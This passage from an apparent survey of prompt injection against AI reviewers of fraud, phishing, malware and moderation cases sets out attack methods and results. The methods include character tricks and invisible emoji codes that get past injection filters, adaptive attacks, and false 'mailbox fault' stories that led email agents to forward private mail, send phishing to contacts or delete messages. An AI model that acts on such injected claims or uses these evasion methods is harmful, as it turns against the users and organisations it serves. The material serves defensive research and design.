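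Contract review closely resembles fraud review, because an LLM examines a document written by the other party. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests prompt injection filters by adding hostile passages to real contracts. It reports few known attacks outside the laboratory, partly because automated contract review is new. Nine of the passages try to direct the review, while three others only assert something or claim authority. The paper treats those three as a serious problem that prompt injection filters are not designed to solve.

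An insurance claim could contain an instruction to approve it or a false statement that an assessor has already inspected the car. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that most current defences look for instructions and so largely overlook false statements. But the paper also cites a test in which comments falsely saying that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. The cover stories in *ALIBI* were much more successful against Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because they explained the suspicious features that the model could see.

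A reviewer can check the insurer's own files for a record of a supposed inspection. For an identity document, the reviewer can ask the issuing authority whether the number is valid, if the authority offers that service. Many passports also contain a chip with digitally signed data, which a forger can't alter without invalidating the signature. A photograph doesn't include the chip's data, so a company that accepts only photographs can't make this check.

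### Using records to support a verdict

Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, propose that a model retrieve evidence before it judges a message. In their design, an LLM first identifies features such as the sender's apparent aim, the urgency and the requested action. A search program uses these features to find confirmed scams, company policies and other reference material. The LLM then receives the message with this evidence and returns a score and an explanation. When a new scam appears, staff can add it to the reference material without retraining the model.

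In a test with ChatGPT-4, retrieval reduced false positives from 17.2% to 3.5% and false negatives from 7.3% to 5.8%. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages were scams, the model alone would catch 927 of them and flag about 17,000 harmless messages. With retrieval, it would catch 942 scams and flag about 3,500 harmless ones, so precision would rise from 5% to 21%.

The test covered only part of the design, because the model retrieved labelled examples of scams but no company policies or transactions. The test scams were artificial, and Chan and Chan do not say how many messages they used. The published samples from the retrieval collection contain the words "fake link" in place of a web address. If the test messages had the same placeholder, it would have revealed which messages were scams.

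A shop could apply the same idea to a refund request. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 set of sheets arrived torn and that an employee already promised a refund.

1. An LLM extracts the order number, the item, the fault and the supposed promise from the message.
2. An ordinary program retrieves the order, the payment, the carrier's delivery record, the customer's earlier claims and the refund policy.
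3. The program checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the carrier delivered it, that the claim is within the time limit and that the shop has a record of the promise.
4. The LLM judges whether the photograph matches the item and the described fault.
5. The policy decides whether the shop pays, asks for the item back or sends the case to a person.

The records don't show whether the sheets were torn, but they limit what the customer can gain by inventing other facts. A promise that exists only in the customer's message has no effect in the third step. A false shipping receipt would also fail if the shop checked the carrier's system instead. The policy also prevents a customer with a persuasive story from getting more than the rules allow.

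Chan and Chan also use purchase history to verify customers when they log in. An LLM asks customers about their records and accepts correct answers even if they are worded differently. It accepted 99.5% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones. However, the wrong answers did not come from a thief who had studied the victim, and someone who has broken into a customer's email may find every order confirmation there.

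### When the fraudster can shape the records

Records are useful because they are expensive or difficult to change, but the fraudster often has some influence over them.

| Record | Why it helps | How a fraudster can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Account age and purchases | A good history takes time and money to build | Make honest purchases first, or take over an old account |
| Device | A familiar device suggests the usual customer | Use many devices, or control the victim's own |
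| Carrier's delivery record | The carrier writes it | Send back an empty parcel, which the carrier still records as delivered |
| Notes in the case file | They show what happened earlier | Make a false statement that a later reader takes for an established fact |
| Collection of reported scams | Many people contribute to it | Submit false reports |
| Earlier verdicts | They show how the company treated similar cases | Get one false claim approved and repeat it |

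Gabani warns that retrieval makes the source of evidence another target, because an attacker who can add a document to the collection may influence every case in which the model retrieves it. Genuine case files can also contain text from an attacker, who can write anything in the message attached to a payment but has little room for persuasion in the amount field. One investigation system in the survey combines reliable structured records with this kind of free text. Its evaluation covered 500 investigations but no adversarial attacks.

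A company needs to record who wrote each part of a case file, as Santos-Grueiro's RARE-Guard does for evidence from a program. An employee's note that "the customer says the parcel was empty" reliably records what the customer said, but it is not evidence about the parcel. If an LLM shortens the note to "the parcel was empty", the next reader may treat the customer's claim as the company's own finding. A photograph, a receipt and a police report from the same customer support a claim much less than three independent sources would.

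An account's good history is least useful for detecting fraud when the fraudster did not create it. A thief who takes over an account also takes over the victim's years of honest purchases, and a new device or delivery address may be the only warning. In a romance or investment scam, even those signs are missing, because the victim logs in as usual and sends the money willingly. The bank then has to look at the recipient's account, which is suspicious if it opened last week and has already received large payments from several strangers, however trustworthy the sender is.

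## What the cases share and which defences worked

The eight cases differ most in how much of the evidence the attacker writes, and this largely determines which defences are available. A bank or shop can compare a customer's story with its own records, while a moderator may have only the post itself.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Aim | Seen in use? | Success shown? | Best measured defence |
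|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's phishing triage agent | The email, the linked page and any attachment | A closed alert | No known attack on the agent | Not tested | Readers who did not see the agent's verdict caught 83% of planted errors |
| Phishing emails with text for AI | The email, including its hidden parts | A benign verdict or none | Yes, since 2024 | Not against a commercial filter | Checks on senders, links and other features flagged over 99% of one campaign with invisible characters |
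| Phishing websites | The page and its code, but not the brand's own domain | Any answer except "phishing" | Laboratory | Yes, on 40–85% of pages with a simple prompt | InjectDefuser left GPT-5 with 0.3% failures, but Llama 4 with 62% |
| Malware that addresses the analyst | Everything in the file | A clean verdict or an abandoned analysis | Yes, in at least 84 samples | In a vendor's tests, in about 35% of runs | None measured |
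| Reverse-engineering experiments | Strings, names and file details, while the harmful code must still work | A false report or an unsafe action | Laboratory | Yes, a cover story changed up to 30 of 35 verdicts | A permission check blocked all 15 unsafe proposals |
| Software packages and agent skills | The whole package or skill | A refusal or a clean verdict | Yes for packages, laboratory for most disguised skills | Not for packages, but over 90% of packed skills got past scanners | Running the skill caught 84–91% of real malicious ones |
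| Moderation | The wording and appearance of the post | Keeping a harmful post up or getting a harmless one removed | Yes for disguised posts, laboratory for automatic rewriting | Yes, for 80% of posts after 12 rounds | Training against false comments cut the loss of accuracy to 1–3% |
| Scam and fraud review | The message, photographs and documents | A payment, refund or approval | Yes | Not for instructions to an AI, but rewording cut recall by 13–15 points | Training and a vote of older classifiers raised recall from 73% to 85% |

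Attackers have already written text aimed at AI systems that filter email, analyse malware, scan packages and review advertisements. Nobody has publicly shown that such text changed the verdict of a system in commercial use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that lets a phishing email through may never find out why. Moderation is a partial exception, because the Chinese posts in EvoHarmBench got past real platforms, although their messages were disguised and did not address the machine.

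The more successful defences mostly use something the attacker did not write, such as a list of a brand's domains, a record of what a skill did or a list of permitted actions. However, most of the figures in the last column come from attacks that nobody revised in response to the defence.

### Why an average error rate misleads

A system that gives the wrong verdict on 2% of the hostile items in a test may miss more than 2% in use, because attackers choose what to send rather than sending items at random. They can try again after a failure, and once something works they can send it to everyone.

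If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% after 10 attempts, just over 50% after 35 and 87% after 100. A system that is right 98% of the time would therefore probably fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

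Real attempts are not independent, however, and tests that give an attacker many tries show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives figures for that model's successor, Opus 4.6, operating a computer through the screen.

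| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after more attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

Success rose much more slowly than the formula predicts. If attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent, the success rate would have reached 63% after 21 tries. This is probably because some targets are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is likely facing a hard one.

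Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on one system in ten and never on the others. Its average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen system has only about a 10% chance of at least one success. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 100 such systems has an 87% chance. Phishers usually send their emails to many organisations, so the larger figure may describe their chances better. If all the organisations use the same product, though, a message that fails at one will probably fail at most of them, and a message that works could get into nearly all.

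Attackers also learn from their failures. In EvoHarmBench, twelve rounds of rewriting roughly doubled the share of harmful posts that passed. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection before it works, and advises organisations to log failed tool calls, which may reveal the early attempts. But if an attacker practises privately on an open-source scanner or the same commercial model, the defender's logs will contain only the version that works.

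A better measure than the average is the share of targets an attacker can defeat within a stated number of attempts, revising the attack after each failure. Gray Swan's results for repeated attempts are closer to this measure than a single error rate is.

### Filters that look for injections

An organisation can put a filter in front of its model to detect and block injected instructions. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six filters with altered versions of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules). They altered the characters in twelve ways, for example by replacing letters with lookalikes or adding invisible characters. They also used eight programs that find the words that most influence a filter and misspell them or replace them with synonyms.

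The table gives the average share of altered prompt injections that got past each filter. The sixth filter, made by Nvidia, looks only for jailbreaks.

| Filter | Altered characters | Altered words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |

No filter did well against both kinds of change. A company that tested Prompt Guard only with reworded prompts would have thought it nearly perfect. The most successful method hid the prompt in invisible codes attached to an emoji and got every prompt past every filter. It should also be the easiest to stop, because a program can remove these codes, unlike synonyms, before the filter or the model reads the text.

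Attackers can also use one filter to learn how to get past another. Microsoft's filter does not show how confident it is in a verdict, so Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI's filter, which is open to anyone, to find the most influential words. This helped seven of the eight word-changing methods get more prompt injections past Microsoft's filter, with a gain of up to about ten percentage points.

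These figures measure only whether the filter let a prompt through. For the attack to succeed, the model behind the filter must also understand the altered text and act on it. Several of the researchers work for Mindgard, a security vendor that benefits from evidence that filters are weak. The filter makers may have improved their products since the tests. The researchers first told them about the weaknesses in February 2024, which gave them over a year's notice.

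### Published defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test of twelve defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers attacked each one with methods suited to it. In their automatic attacks, a program writes candidate texts, tests them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 people.

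| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
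| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Success rates for fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. InjectDefuser, too, relies partly on marking untrusted text.

Developers train models to rank instructions so that they will follow the operator and ignore orders in the data. StruQ, a similar defence, trains a model to separate the operator's instructions from the data. The attacks defeated StruQ in every case the researchers tried, usually by imitating a message from the operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training gave meaningful protection there only when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

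Of the twelve defences, Data Sentinel was tested in the setting closest to triage, because the test involved labels. It prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat the word. In the test, the attacker tried to make the target model do a different task from the one it was given, such as judging whether a passage was spam instead of whether it was positive or negative. The attack got past the check every time, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The attack worked partly by redefining the labels without openly rejecting the original task. An attacker could try the same with "malicious" and "benign".

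Many texts that got past the filters did not look hostile. Some presented the attacker's action as a routine company rule or a necessary step in the user's task. A filter that blocked such sentences would also block many ordinary business messages. Combining several filters did not solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited defence against unsophisticated attackers.

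In a selected set of scenarios, the competition's human participants together defeated every defence, while automatic search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. The researchers checked all the successes by hand, because an AI grader can be fooled by the text it is grading.

The programs had advantages that a phisher may lack, including plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. Most of the tests also concerned forbidden actions or harmful answers rather than verdicts. But the people in the competition succeeded with only limited information and feedback. The results are good evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks does not show that a defence is safe.

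AI developers have since taken part in more testing of this kind. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, run by Gray Swan. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped write the paper.

### How well newer models resist

Developers now publish prompt-injection results for new models, and the figures vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's May 2026 results for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the next model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's August results.

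| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.0%, or 2.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
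| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content the model reads | 3.8% |

The tests may have differed, so the rise from 0% to 7% in coding between Opus 4.6 and 4.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the later model was weaker. For GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions in outside content succeeded about 75 times as often as direct attacks. The rate for outside content is the relevant one for a triage system, because it constantly reads text from strangers.

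In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model's results are similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Anthropic also found it more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In tests without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, so it may be less likely to refuse to analyse malware. However, Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin of its jailbreak filters while it worked to reduce their false positives, and those filters could still interrupt a security company's work.

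### Rare or impossible to eliminate

The case for optimism rests on these recent improvements. The Decoder suggests in its headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, and Anthropic calls the model nearly immune in the company's own software. Developers can also generate attacks automatically, as OpenAI did when it used a model called GPT-Red to produce its direct attacks on GPT-5.6. With such a program, a developer could keep training its model on new attacks. Nasr and colleagues' comparison with image recognition suggests that this could work better than training on a fixed list of attacks.

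David C argues that the underlying weakness, the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, will remain. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable". He therefore warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and says an LLM may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

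He fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which companies largely ignored until attacks peaked around 2010. Years of breaches then led to safer default settings. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a blunter assessment from the security specialist Bruce Schneier, written in August 2025: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

The best results of 2026, which came after Schneier wrote, show that developers can make injections much less likely to succeed. Those results do not refute David C, since a model can resist nearly every attack in a test without having a reliable boundary. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios, and at that rate an attacker who keeps trying could eventually succeed.

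False claims can mislead a system that gives verdicts, even if its model never obeys an injected instruction. In the *ALIBI* experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored direct orders but usually accepted a false story about a security product as true. Developers' injection tests mostly measure whether a model carries out an attacker's instruction, so they may miss this weakness.

### When the reader can also act

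Misjudging one email can let a phisher in, but an email agent that follows a phisher's instructions can expose the rest of the mailbox. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search, draft, send and delete email for their users. The attacker, who knows only the user's address, sends one email meant to make the agent that reads it do one of four things: forward private messages, send phishing to the user's contacts, give the user a false summary, or clutter or delete the user's mail.

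The researchers ran 480 trials with six models and four kinds of agent software. Standard injections, which order the agent to do something else, succeeded in 5–8% of trials. The best automatically improved version succeeded in 33%, and the researchers' own attack in 74%.

The attack gave the agent false information about the mailbox, such as a storage fault, and presented the attacker's action as the repair needed before the agent could finish the user's task. The agent could then treat the action as part of helping the user. In all 353 successful trials, the models' recorded reasoning treated the false fault as real. The attack success rate fell to 23% without the false fault and to 40% without the explanation that linked the fault to the action. macOS.Gaslight also uses false system messages, but to make an AI analyst stop.

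The attack succeeded in 58% of trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, and 85% against DeepSeek-V3.2. Stronger models have appeared since, but the gap between 5–8% and 74% on the same models still shows how much a resistance figure depends on the attack. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged only 5–9% of the emails.

Wu and colleagues then tested 63 existing email applications, using their own accounts and invented private messages. They eventually hijacked every application with every model, in fewer than two attempts on average. Using Claude, the safer model, instead of DeepSeek raised the average from 1.4 to 2.4 attempts. Fifty-seven of the applications acted without asking the user to approve each step. The researchers reported the flaws to 67 software makers, and 22 acknowledged the risk, but the flaws were still unfixed when the paper appeared.

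The researchers also compared defences.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Four ways of marking text or repeating instructions | 71–73% |
| Three LLM-based detectors | 70–71% |
| A warning not to trust unverified claims about the mailbox | 61% |
| A check that each action serves the user's task | 38% |
| Limits on which tools the agent may use for each task | 27% |
| Checking claims with the mail server and each action against the task | 0% |

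The last defence, EmailStateGuard, uses an ordinary program to check an email's claims against the mail server's records, instead of relying on the model to judge whether they are plausible. If an email says the mailbox is full and the records contradict this, the program blocks the action. Even if the claim is true, the program checks whether the action and its recipient fit the user's request, since a full mailbox doesn't justify sending copies to a stranger.

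The attack failed in all 480 trials against EmailStateGuard, which is a strong result, but Wu and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence. EmailStateGuard also depends on the mail server having a record of whatever the attacker lies about, so it could not check whether an invoice is genuine or whether a colleague really requested a payment.

False summaries were the most successful of the four attacks, at 79%. They require no permission to send or delete anything, so asking the user to approve sensitive actions does not prevent them. The same is true of false benign verdicts.

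Agents that run commands carry a larger risk than a wrong verdict. The AI Now Institute, an American AI policy research organisation, found that when an agent is asked to check untrusted code for security problems, text in that code can turn it against the user's computer. If a malware analyst's agent can reach the company's network or stored passwords, the file under examination may gain access to them too.

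### Designs that keep text away from the controls

David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. He cites Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) as one of the first major proposals for building them into a system. Their design, CaMeL, separates the model that plans from the model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, explains the original design. Applied to email triage, it would work roughly as follows:

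1. A planning model sees only the operator's request, for example to close an alert if the email is harmless. It writes the steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step needs information from the email, a second model reads the email and returns a value, such as "benign".
4. The interpreter stores the value with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
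5. Before the interpreter calls a tool, it compares the labels with a security policy and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

An instruction hidden in the email can reach the second model but not the planning model, so it can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the mailbox. The attacker can at most change the value that the second model returns.

Without the labels, an attacker could still do harm by changing a value. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in a document. An attacker who controls the document could supply another address. The interpreter can prevent the theft because the labels record that the address came from an untrusted source and that this source is not allowed to read the report.

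*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL's protection with a sandbox, which restricts what an entire program may do. If a sandbox allows an agent to send email, an injection can still leak private data in an ordinary-looking email. CaMeL can allow one email and block another according to where the data came from. It also works with a commercial model that the customer cannot inspect or retrain. However, even its restricted Python is difficult to analyse before it runs, so it is hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. *CaMeLoT* aims to add checks before the code runs.

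### Why a verdict remains exposed

In the triage example, the value an attacker can change is the verdict. A phishing email with a convincing cover story makes the second model return "benign", the interpreter follows its plan correctly, and the alert closes. The interpreter has followed no instructions from the email and made no unauthorised tool calls.

The labels do not help here, because every verdict based on the email has the same label, whether the email is legitimate or malicious. If the policy lets a value from a stranger's email close an alert, the attack works. If the policy forbids it, the agent can never close an alert based on what it has read, and the organisation loses most of the expected time savings.

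Isolation still limits the damage. If the second model may return only "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", an injection cannot use the model's answer to send a password or a command to another program. The interpreter can also ensure that the verdict affects only the alert for that email. At worst, each such email then causes a false negative instead of a break-in.

A designer can reduce the attacker's influence further by requiring evidence from another source before the system closes a case. The plan might include looking up who owns the linked domain, opening the attachment in an isolated environment or checking the mail server's records for earlier correspondence between the company and the sender. The labels would show that these results did not come from the text of the email. But the results may not establish whether the email is honest. A message from a colleague's hijacked account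 can have a familiar sender, no link and no attachment, and contain only a request to pay a new supplier. In moderation, the text is often both the offence and the evidence, so the system cannot judge a post without reading it.
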